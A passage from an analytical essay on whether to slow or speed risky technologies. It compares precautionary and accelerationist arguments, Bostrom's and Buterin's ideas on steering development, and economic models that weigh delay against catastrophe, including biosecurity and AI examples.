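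Andreessen claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing AI that could have saved people is a form of murder. Delaying a useful medical technology can certainly lead to deaths, but to show that every delay causes more deaths than it prevents, he would also have to count the people whom the delay protects. Fortune (2023) raised this objection in its reply, asking about the lives AI could end and whether anyone was seriously calling to slow AI in medicine. The charge of murder is weaker still, since someone who delays a technology to test it is usually trying to save lives.

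Andreessen also wrongly claims that opponents of nuclear power stations devised the precautionary principle to stop them. The principle came from broader environmental policy.

### The argument they share

These writers disagree about how much to restrict, but most of them rely on some or all of the same premises:

1. People discover most harms only by using a technology.
2. They can correct most of those harms.
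3. Delay has real victims, although nobody can identify them.
4. The public blames regulators for the harms they allow, but not for the benefits they prevent.
5. Restrictions protect established companies from new competitors.

If all five are true, governments will tend to restrict too much, and a presumption in favour of innovation would correct the bias.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the best case that some harms can be discovered only through use. In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published on The Technium, he observes that people first worried about cars' engines exploding and brakes failing. Pollution and long commutes appeared only when millions of people were driving. Collingridge used the same example to show that by then the car was very hard to control. Kelly proposes monitoring technologies for as long as people use them, which helps if someone can still act on the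 results. When research is misused, though, the first clear evidence might be an attack.

To show that people can correct most harms, Thierer argues in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* that planes, trains and cars were all very risky at first and became safer only because people learned from failures. Kelly adds that society can often find a better use for a harmful technology, such as using the insecticide DDT for malaria control in homes instead of crop spraying. These are good examples of technologies whose makers or users could change course, which a scientist who has published a dangerous method cannot do.

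Journalists can find the people harmed by a dangerous product that regulators approved, while the victims of delay are easy to overlook, so regulators have a reason to be too cautious. But officials can also face pressure in the other direction. According to Short, governments often cut corners to avoid short-term costs, and British officials spent years reassuring the public about BSE. Funders and universities gain prestige from discoveries, so the people reviewing an experiment are not necessarily biased against it.

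Regulation plausibly reduces competition, because a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a small one. Wildavsky thought this was dangerous as well as unfair. If only a few large organisations remain, they are likely to respond to a surprise in the same way, which may be the wrong one. For research on dangerous pathogens, however, having few laboratories may be an advantage, since inspectors can supervise ten more closely than a thousand.

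### Errors that nobody survives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that trial and error does not work for risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because it depends on someone being left to learn from the error. Supporters of pressing ahead cannot use the historical record to answer this objection, because nobody would be alive to study it if a technology had already ended humanity.

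Surviving a century is at most weak evidence that technology is unlikely to end humanity. Suppose there are two kinds of world, equally common at the start. Technology has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year in one kind and a 1% chance in the other. After a century, people survive in about 90% of the safer worlds and 37% of the more dangerous ones, and all the survivors have a record with no fatal failure. Some philosophers conclude that the survivors cannot tell from this record which kind of world they live in. Others think they should favour the safer kind because more of those worlds still have people in them, but only by a factor of about 2.5.

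Trial and error can fail even when people would survive the errors. In *Averting Catastrophe*, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) give several reasons. A single trial may expose billions of people, the damage may be irreversible, and evidence of it may take decades to appear. Persuasive evidence of harm from DDT took about 25 years to emerge. There may also be too many hazards to monitor. By the late 1980s, American businesses were using more than 60,000 chemicals.

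Morone and Woodhouse found that risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, which they attribute partly to deliberate precautions. In the areas they studied, including nuclear power and toxic chemicals, regulators had often built in protections to limit the damage from mistakes and ordered tests instead of waiting for harm to appear. Wildavsky's supporters could cite the safety record as evidence for resilience, but it reflects anticipation as well as trial and error, so permissive policy alone does not explain it.

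Fuller distrusts this line of argument. In an essay for IEET, a transhumanist think tank, he writes that talk of "existential risk" has given the precautionary principle "a new lease on life" as a general worldview. He has a point if people invoke extinction against any technology they dislike. The remedy is to ask how the particular technology could credibly cause extinction.

### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it

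Wildavsky judged policies by their total benefits and harms. Short objects that this ignores fairness, because the people who gain from an experiment may not be the ones its failure would hurt. Fuller's favoured example avoids this problem by using volunteers. He describes a proposal for research ships just outside territorial waters, where vetted people could consent to experiments that ordinary review boards would reject. He adds that the researchers should publish all their results. Consent is enough when only the volunteers are in danger, but it would not justify work on a contagious virus that could spread to people on land.

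Compensation is similarly limited, because a company with assets of $1 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only a thousandth of it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company too little reason to be careful. Short adds that American injury law has a poor record with diseases that appear long after exposure.

Wildavsky's 1979 letter gave a good reply to the complaint about fairness. He argued that restrictions also distribute risk, and that avoiding nuclear power would hurt poor people if the alternatives cost more. Those people did not agree to the restriction, just as a reactor's neighbours may not have agreed to the reactor, so the need for consent does not automatically favour either side. It does support More's requirement to hear from everyone affected, although that will be difficult when everyone in the world is affected.

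### Wealth and knowledge as protection

The most important reply to all these objections is that wealth and knowledge protect people from dangers of every kind, including unforeseen ones. The Wildavskys' article reports that in the United States, 140 of every 1,000 babies died in infancy in 1900, compared with 7 in 2002. Annual deaths there from pneumonia and influenza fell from about 184 per 100,000 people at the start of the twentieth century to 22 in 2003. The article also cites an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Wildavsky therefore wanted every safety regulation to pass a minimum test, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* describes as saving more people than it kills. A very expensive rule could fail this test by leaving people too poor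 to protect themselves in other ways.

Short accepts that richer societies are generally safer but doubts Wildavsky's explanation. Governments helped make them safer through public health monitoring, which is a form of anticipation. The trend also does not show that each new technology was worth its risks. Life expectancy rose while cars burned leaded petrol, for example, and it might have risen faster without the lead.

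Wealth protects against some disasters better than others. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 675,000 Americans, and life expectancy in the United States fell sharply before recovering. A richer country with better medicine would probably lose fewer people to the same virus. But recovery requires enough survivors and working institutions, and wealth cannot help after a disaster that destroys both. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) concludes that building resilience and analysing risks in advance are about equally suitable for such threats, which is a reason to do both.

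Some advocates reply that restraint could be fatal too, because people may need new technology to survive a natural plague or some other threat. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports a debate in which several participants likewise stressed the existential risk of not building AI. The argument is sound, but it supports only the technologies that would help. The futurist David Wood (2023), answering an essay by More on AI, objects to framing the choice as stopping or hurrying. A government could, for instance, speed up vaccine research while forbidding experiments that make a virus more contagious.

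### The exceptions they accept

Most of these writers leave some room for restraint, though their grounds differ.

| Writer | What he accepts | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Wildavsky | Preventing some large-scale harms | Anticipation works when people can predict the danger and know the remedy |
| More | Proportionate restrictions | The harm is both severe and significantly probable |
| Thierer | Strict controls on autonomous weapons, and some limits on nuclear and chemical technology | Unrestricted use could plainly cause grave harm |
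| Fuller | Precaution in specific cases | Its advocates have met the burden of proof |
| Kelly | Reducing known problems and redirecting harmful technologies | Bans mostly move a technology elsewhere |
| Andreessen | No exceptions in his manifesto | Slowing technology costs lives |

Wildavsky's ground for choosing resilience is too narrow, because it leaves out how bad the harm would be. By his reasoning, a danger that is hard to predict would call for resilience even if nobody could recover from it. He had seen this problem earlier, when he and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Taleb and his colleagues give a similar reason for precaution against ruin.

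Thierer considers the precautionary principle the right default where unrestricted use would clearly be catastrophic, and Jason Crawford, another advocate of technological progress, opposes building mirror bacteria. But Thierer expects critics to prove the danger through cost-benefit analysis, whereas Taleb and his colleagues expect developers to prove safety. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so neither side can offer a record of use, and the decision depends on how much weight to give to theory and to evidence from similar organisms.

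## The case for steering: slow the dangerous work, speed the protective work

Advocates of steering want different technologies to advance at different speeds. They agree with accelerationists that new technology often fixes problems older technology caused, but they don't expect the fix to arrive in time by itself. They also agree with advocates of precaution that some work should wait, and they want the delay used to build defences.

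### Changing the order

Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper on existential risks, and Nielsen (2024) reprints the passage in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom thought it almost impossible to suppress a profitable technology everywhere if people could make it without rare materials or large factories, but he thought people could affect how fast each technology develops and perhaps which comes first. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Nielsen finds Bostrom too dismissive of bans, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as most people want a lock on their door even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

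The order matters because risk builds up while a danger exists and its remedy doesn't. Suppose that a dangerous technique arrives ten years before the defence against it, with a 2% chance of catastrophe in each of those years. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Bringing both forward by three years leaves the gap, and the 18%, unchanged. Delaying the technique by five years, or bringing the defence forward by five, reduces the chance to about 10%. (In some growth models, faster progress in general also buys safety, because richer societies spend more on it.)

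Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a proposal for funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. The biological examples below come from Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which draws on the same work.

| Type | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or makes a catastrophe possible | Making a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily |
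| Safety | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Building deliberate weak points into the altered pathogen |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk without changing the risky technology | A vaccine against the whole class of pathogens |
| Substitute | Gives a similar benefit at less risk | Vaccinating wild animals without using a vaccine virus that spreads by itself |

Slowing dangerous research is harder than speeding up protective research. If twenty laboratories could each run a dangerous experiment, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is worth doing, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. The same arithmetic helps protective projects. If each of twenty funders has only a 10% chance of seeing a project's value, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 88%. Sandberg is therefore more hopeful about speeding up protective work,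 which also meets less political resistance than cutting a field's funding.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it by even a decade does great harm. But he thinks pursuing profit will not automatically produce the right technologies, so people have to choose a direction. He calls his position "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

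Buterin wants to promote technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. His examples include:

- infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, since he expects supply failures to kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts and radiation;
- vaccines, clean indoor air and early detection of epidemics;
- secure chips in phones, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are;
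- Community Notes, the system on Twitter that displays corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

He prefers these to central control because whoever is in charge may be the source of the danger. His restatement, *d/acc* (2025), points out that several governments funded gain-of-function research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Good defences also reduce the need for coercion, because the faster people can make a vaccine, the less reason a government has to police those who might spread the disease. Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and credits Switzerland's mountains with helping to preserve its decentralised government. A few favourable cases are weak evidence, since many mountainous countries have had harsh rulers.

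Buterin's own best example of successful steering also involved central control. He credits the recovery of the ozone layer to international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, under which governments restricted ozone-depleting chemicals. The decentralised defence would have been better sunscreen, which would not have protected crops or plankton. By 2025 Buterin had partly accepted the point. The criticism of his first essay that he found most compelling was that accelerating good technology isn't enough if dangerous AI is only a few years away. He now supports legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proves too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power temporarily.

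### An engineered outbreak

An outbreak of an airborne virus shows how the defences work together. Suppose that an attacker infects ten people, that each infected person infects three others on average, and that each round of infection takes five days. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

1. **Early detection.** The third round, on day 15, produces 270 new cases, and the sixth, on day 30, produces 7,290. Noticing the outbreak on day 15 instead of day 30 means responding to an epidemic about a twenty-seventh of the size.
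2. **Air filtration.** If filters and ventilation prevent 40% of infections, each person infects 1.8 others instead of three. The sixth round then produces about 340 cases, even if nobody has noticed the outbreak.
3. **Tests and masks.** If 60% of people respond to a warning by wearing masks and staying home when infected, and this cuts the infections they cause by 80%, the average falls from 1.8 to about 0.94. Once it is below one, the outbreak shrinks.
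4. **Vaccination.** A fully effective vaccine stops an outbreak from growing once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of people each case would otherwise infect. This is 67% in ordinary air but only 44% in filtered air.

Buterin imagines a similar outcome in 2042, when a virus that might once have been five times worse than Covid disappears within two months. He wants a system that takes less than a month to get from the first cases to a vaccine that people anywhere can make locally.

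None of these calculations depends on whether the virus came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal, which is useful because nobody knows which to expect. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports a tournament in which experienced forecasters put the chance of a pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 4% for an engineered pathogen and 3.6% for a natural one. Specialists gave higher figures, about 10% and 8%.

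An attacker could still make the defences less effective. Releasing the virus in ten cities instead of one would multiply the early cases by ten, and altering it might defeat an existing vaccine. Filters are harder to evade because they trap particles whatever genes the virus carries, but they do little against a disease that spreads by touch. These defences would reduce the harm from many outbreaks, but it would still not be safe to let anyone create one.

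### When destruction becomes cheap

Bostrom describes a harder case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

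Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, actually tried to persuade colleagues not to publish related work. In the alternative history, he could not have persuaded them without explaining the danger, which would have spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but somebody would eventually work out why. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy.

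The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law;
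- there is no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake;
- people have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The risk then depends heavily on how many people have access. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, and a million people can make it, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them would use it. If 100 million people can make it, the expected number of attackers is ten, and an attack is almost certain. For a pathogen able to kill billions, Bostrom thinks the threshold could be much lower. If five semi-skilled people could make one in a year, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

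Steering would have to begin before such a discovery, because a defence may take a decade to develop and install, while the first attack might come within weeks. The danger ends once people can afford to use the defence widely. If no defence is possible, as may be true of nuclear explosions, the only protection is to delay the discovery or control the people who could exploit it. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which in some cases would have to be running before the invention.

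Buterin wants to avoid this kind of remedy. A surveillance system that can stop every terrorist can also stop every dissident, and a bad government that controlled it might never lose power. In a blog post replying to the paper, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has not seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computers. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy. His request for data is fair, although there might be no trend to measure before a sudden discovery.

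Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That doubt is enough to justify cheap and limited measures, such as background checks in some laboratories or having a few monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, but not watching everyone, because the surveillance would certainly be dangerous and the black ball may not exist.

### Lions and lambs

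The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the atomic bomb, doubted that anyone could steer technology for long. In his 1955 article *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Clancy quotes, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques are too closely mixed for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought even military secrecy worked for only perhaps five years, and that any attempt to divide a field into useful and harmful subjects would probably fail within ten. He also thought that stopping the harmful parts would, in the long run, mean stopping all technological progress, which no industrial society would accept. He expected people to adapt as they went along.

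The early history of the atomic bomb fits his estimate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and Bostrom reports that without spies it would have needed only another year or two. But some leads last longer. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and Nielsen thinks competitors might need well over a decade to catch up. A rival must reproduce a whole industry's skills to copy such a machine, whereas a biologist may be able to copy a method from a published paper.

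Clancy replies that a separation of several years could be very valuable now, because AI might soon transform society and perhaps provide defences against engineered diseases. The argument does not depend on AI, since a five-year delay nearly halved the chance of catastrophe in the earlier example. But that example assumed that work on the defence continued at full speed. If scientists have to make the dangerous virus to design the vaccine, delaying one delays the other, and the gap stays the same. A few years' lead is therefore enough only if the protective work can proceed separately and someone funds it.

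It can also be hard to tell which work is protective. Nielsen has found that well-informed people often consider the answer obvious but give opposite answers. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles may be more willing to strike first if it no longer fears retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who immunises his own side before releasing the disease. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended surveillance and superintelligent AI as ways to reduce risk, and many people would now count both as dangerous.

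Defensive research can create new dangers too. Scientists have proposed vaccine viruses that would spread among wild animals and prevent diseases from reaching people, but Sandberg warns that a self-spreading virus is an obvious biosecurity risk. Another proposal is to give engineered organisms a different genetic code so that they can't exchange genes with natural ones. These organisms could still be dangerous if the change also gave them an advantage in the wild.

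Experts have misjudged technologies even when they had every reason to look carefully. In the 1960s, Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on how surfaces reflect radar had no significant military value, and censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing a stealth bomber.

Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from its defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Making a pathogen more transmissible meets the first condition, because the experiment's intended result is also the danger. By contrast, it is hard to imagine an attack that uses an air filter. Funders can act on such clear cases and leave doubtful ones, such as brain-computer interfaces, for further study. They should also recheck their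 judgements as a technology develops, as Nielsen recommends.

### Has anyone steered a field on purpose?

Sandbrink and colleagues use low-emission energy as their model. Governments, companies and researchers supported solar power for decades while it was too expensive to compete. They did so at first largely because fossil fuels would run out, and later because of pollution and climate change. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module fell by about 20% each time total shipments doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11% of its starting value. Cheaper modules led to more sales, which made them cheaper again. This is good evidence that sustained support can help a substitute overtake a harmful technology, although it took decades and the planet kept warming in the meantime.

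Money can speed up development much more than that. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by at least a decade. But both were part of a contest with a rival power and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. A programme for cleaner indoor air is unlikely to get funding on that scale.

In the 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with a safety technology called permissive action links, locks that require a code before anyone can use the weapon. Military officers resented the locks, were slow to adopt them properly, and may have set some of the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that engineers should build safety in from the start, because people often defeat protections added later.

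In most of these cases, people acted after the danger was plain. Smog and the thinning ozone layer were measurable, and the bomb had already destroyed two cities. Encryption is the best example of acting earlier. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in current use, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others have been working to introduce resistant systems before anyone builds such a computer. They can design these defenses because they know what kind of machine would carry out the attack, whereas biologists preparing for an engineered pathogen usually don't know what it will be.

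## What the answer depends on: weighing delay against disaster

Delaying a technology gives up whatever good it would have done in the meantime, but it may prevent a disaster. Economists have built models to compare the two. These models show which numbers matter and how far each would have to change to reverse the decision, but they cannot supply the probabilities for a real experiment.

### The value of waiting to learn

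In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a simple comparison of expected benefits makes an irreversible choice look better than it is. People who put off flooding a valley for a reservoir can still build the reservoir later, but once they flood the valley, they can't get it back if they discover that it was more valuable. Waiting therefore has option value, provided that people learn something in the meantime.

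Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150. A regulator can permit it now or wait one period.

- Permitting it now is worth 20 − 15 = 5.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the regulator learns the truth in the meantime, because the regulator will then permit only a harmless technology.
- Waiting is worth 0 if the regulator learns nothing. Permission in the second period would bring a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 15, so the regulator would refuse.

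The regulator should wait if waiting will reveal whether the technology is harmful, and otherwise go ahead. A larger benefit also favours going ahead. If the benefit is *b* per period, permitting now is worth 2*b* − 15 and waiting to learn is worth 0.9*b*, so permitting now is better once *b* exceeds about 13.6.

Research rarely settles a question completely. Suppose a period of study would expose a harmful technology with probability *d* and would never flag a harmless one. Waiting is then worth 9 − 14(1 − *d*), which is more than 5 only if *d* is above about 71%. If the study would detect half of harmful technologies, waiting is worth only 2. Option value is therefore a poor argument for a moratorium without a serious research programme, although a moratorium can also give people time to build defences.

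More uncertainty does not always justify more caution. In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied a pollutant that builds up over time. People who expect to learn more have a reason to keep their options open, but they also have a reason to be less cautious now, because they can expect to handle the problem better later. The prospect of learning more is sure to justify greater caution only under certain conditions. One is that people's prudence (roughly, how much they save against an uncertain future) is at least twice their aversion to risk, on the standard measures of both. Many of the utility functions that economists use do not meet this condition.

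### Adopting a technology gradually

A government can also permit a technology in some uses before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology only if

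gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*,

where *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and *L* is the lasting loss if it does.

In the numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors would get stuck. At first, then, a sector should adopt only if its yearly gain exceeds 0.5% of the lasting loss. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ* slightly. After 20 such years, *μ* is about 8% and the required gain is about 0.2% of the loss. The sectors with the least potential for damage adopt first. The old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

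A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do in a sector is larger than what it produces there. One reason is that the potential damage grows along with the technology. The other is that faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay would sacrifice little by comparison, while a disaster would destroy a great deal. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner, as accelerationists would expect.

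Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems but would require detailed information. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

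Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Collingridge's dilemma arises because this is often false. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore models both learning by waiting and learning by doing. In the earlier example, suppose that only use can reveal the danger, and that the regulator allows a trial at a tenth of the full scale. If the possible loss also shrinks to a tenth, the trial brings a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 1.5. Permitting the technology fully if it proves harmless adds an expected benefit of 9. The total is 1 − 1.5 + 9 = 8.5, nearly as good as learning the truth without risk. But if a small trial could cause the whole loss, as with a virus that spreads by itself, the expected loss stays at 15 and the total is 1 − 15 + 9 = −5.

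Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a technology can expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows. A company may know more, but it has less reason to fear harm to others. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it is probably worried about something, and society benefits from its caution. If it wants to go faster, the regulator cannot tell whether the company has good news or merely expects to profit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule does better in the worst case, whatever the company knows. The adaptive speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

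The proof assumes one company whose scale the regulator can measure and restrain. That assumption fits a product better than a published laboratory method, which can reach everyone at once.

### How much evidence is enough?

In signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding when to act on unclear evidence, precaution and permission are two settings of a single threshold. The regulator asks how many times likelier the evidence would be if the technology were harmful than if it were harmless. It should restrict the technology when this ratio exceeds

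(probability of harmless ÷ probability of harmful) × (cost of wrongly restricting ÷ cost of wrongly permitting).

In the two-period example, banning a harmless technology loses 20. Permitting a harmful one loses 130, the harm of 150 minus the benefit of 20. The threshold is 9 × 20/130, or about 1.4, so the regulator permits the technology by default but bans it on fairly modest evidence of danger. If the possible harm is 1,500 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.12. The regulator then bans the technology by default and permits it only if the evidence is more than eight times as likely if the technology is harmless as if it is harmful. The regulator follows the same rule in both cases, but the larger possible harm moves the burden of proof from the critics to the innovators.

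A less burdensome precaution lowers the threshold of evidence for acting, just as a larger danger does. Suppose close supervision would prevent a loss of 150 but itself cause a loss of only 2. The threshold for supervision is 9 × 2/148, which is again about 0.12. Evidence too weak to justify a ban can therefore be more than enough to justify supervision, so the amount of evidence that "precaution" requires depends on which measure is proposed.

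If the available tests barely distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones, the evidence ratio stays close to 1 and further testing will rarely change the decision. The decision then depends on the prior odds and how bad each error would be. People who distrust the scientists are in a similar position, so they tend to divide according to which error would hurt them more. The strongest versions of precaution and permission treat one of the errors as infinitely bad, which makes the threshold zero or infinite, so no evidence can change the decision.

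### Is faster science worth the risk?

Clancy asks whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science as a whole. He compares the world as it is with one in which science pauses for a year. The pause leaves future people somewhat poorer and less healthy, but it also postpones what he calls the "time of perils". He estimates that this period will begin around 2038, when small groups become able to engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones.

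His simplest version concerns a parent who cares equally about a child and a future grandchild. The child is born just as the time of perils begins, and each year of it carries an extra probability *d* of death. If the child dies, the grandchild will never exist, so an extra year of peril means an expected loss of 2*d* lifetimes. A year of science makes the grandchild's lifetime about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life. These gains total 0.386% of a lifetime, so the parent should prefer a pause only if *d* is above about 0.19%.

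A year of science is estimated to raise later incomes by 0.25% and to account for about 56% of the yearly rise in life expectancy. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and that the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person, whereas an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks.

In Clancy's full models, a pause in science is worthwhile only if the new dangers would kill, on average, at least an additional 0.13% to 0.15% of people each year. Covid caused about 10 million excess deaths in 2021, or roughly 0.13% of humanity. If there were no time of perils, a dollar spent on science would do about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. A simpler model gives about 330 times, but it assumes that pausing science for a year would slow population growth forever. Clancy prefers a figure of around 60.

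Clancy takes the risks from the forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting near-term events, and half were specialists. Only 14 participants were experts in biosecurity. Participants made their own forecasts, debated them in groups, and then revised them. To convert the forecasts into yearly risks, Clancy had to make further assumptions, such as that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kills 2% on average.

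| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Risk of human extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Return to science, ignoring extinction | 68 times the benchmark | 48 times the benchmark |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | About 19,000 to 91,000 years | About 95 to 470 years |

The experts' estimate is about 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times for extinction. The gap for deaths hardly matters, because even the experts' figure is less than a third of the break-even level. If extinction is impossible, continuing is the better choice under both forecasts.

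The second gap can reverse the conclusion, because extinction would also eliminate all future human wellbeing. Clancy measures this loss in years of the world's present wellbeing. Someone who values the future at 1,000 such years should prefer a pause if the experts are right and oppose it if the superforecasters are right. That value depends heavily on how much future wellbeing counts today. If the population stays constant and incomes grow by 1% a year, discounting future wellbeing by 1.4% a year makes the future worth about 95 years. A rate of 0.2% makes it worth about 1,750 years, and a rate of 0.05% about 19,000.

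Other dangers also reduce the value of preventing any one catastrophe. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people often overestimate this value because they ignore the background risk. If other causes have a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, humanity's expected future is only about 100 years long. Someone who thinks the world is very dangerous in general therefore has less reason to give up present benefits to remove one danger.

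Clancy trusts the superforecasters more than the experts. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower extinction risks. People who worried most about AI also gave higher odds of disasters from asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. In an earlier exercise, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022, but only one apparently occurred. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the experts' exact figure, though one attack is too small a sample to show much about rare catastrophes.

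He gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right. He also thinks it about as likely as not that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, so that a pause would come too late, and about as likely as not that faster science would end the danger sooner. Multiplying the chances that each of these is false gives about a 6% probability that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He accepts that this doesn't settle the matter, since the loss in those cases could be enormous, but he doesn't calculate further because he distrusts models so far from historical experience.

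In a rough calculation, giving the experts' estimate a 25% weight produces an average extinction risk about 36 times the superforecasters' figure. In his preferred model, that lowers the break-even value of the future from about 19,000 years to about 500, though his other two doubts would raise it again. A reader who mostly agrees with the superforecasters still can't ignore the experts' estimate unless it is almost certainly wrong.

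### Can faster growth be safer?

In Clancy's main model, the time of perils ends only if society is transformed, for example by AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if technology will eventually make people safe, faster growth can reduce the total risk by getting them there sooner. They start with a model in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose a dangerous stage of development carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe per year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If all technology develops twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the risk is about 4.9%. Stopping development would be worse in the long run, since even a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years.

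The gap between danger and remedy shrinks here because progress is also faster during the gap. If both arrived the same number of years earlier, the gap would not change.

Their second argument is that rich societies will pay more for safety. As people become richer, an extra purchase adds less to their lives, while staying alive becomes more valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly risk as proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people don't give up for safety. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling *A* doubles the risk, but giving up 30% of consumption multiplies it by 0.7², or about half. People are then about as safe as before and can still consume 40% more. With good policy, risk can therefore rise at first and later fall, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar curve in economics.

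Clancy finds some support for the idea that science responds to danger. The US institute for infectious diseases received large budget increases in response to AIDS and to fears of bioterrorism, and about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about Covid. Both groups in the tournament also expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, with the experts' figure falling from 0.41% to 0.13% on Clancy's conversion. But the response to AIDS and Covid came after people had started dying, and an engineered pandemic might leave less time to respond.

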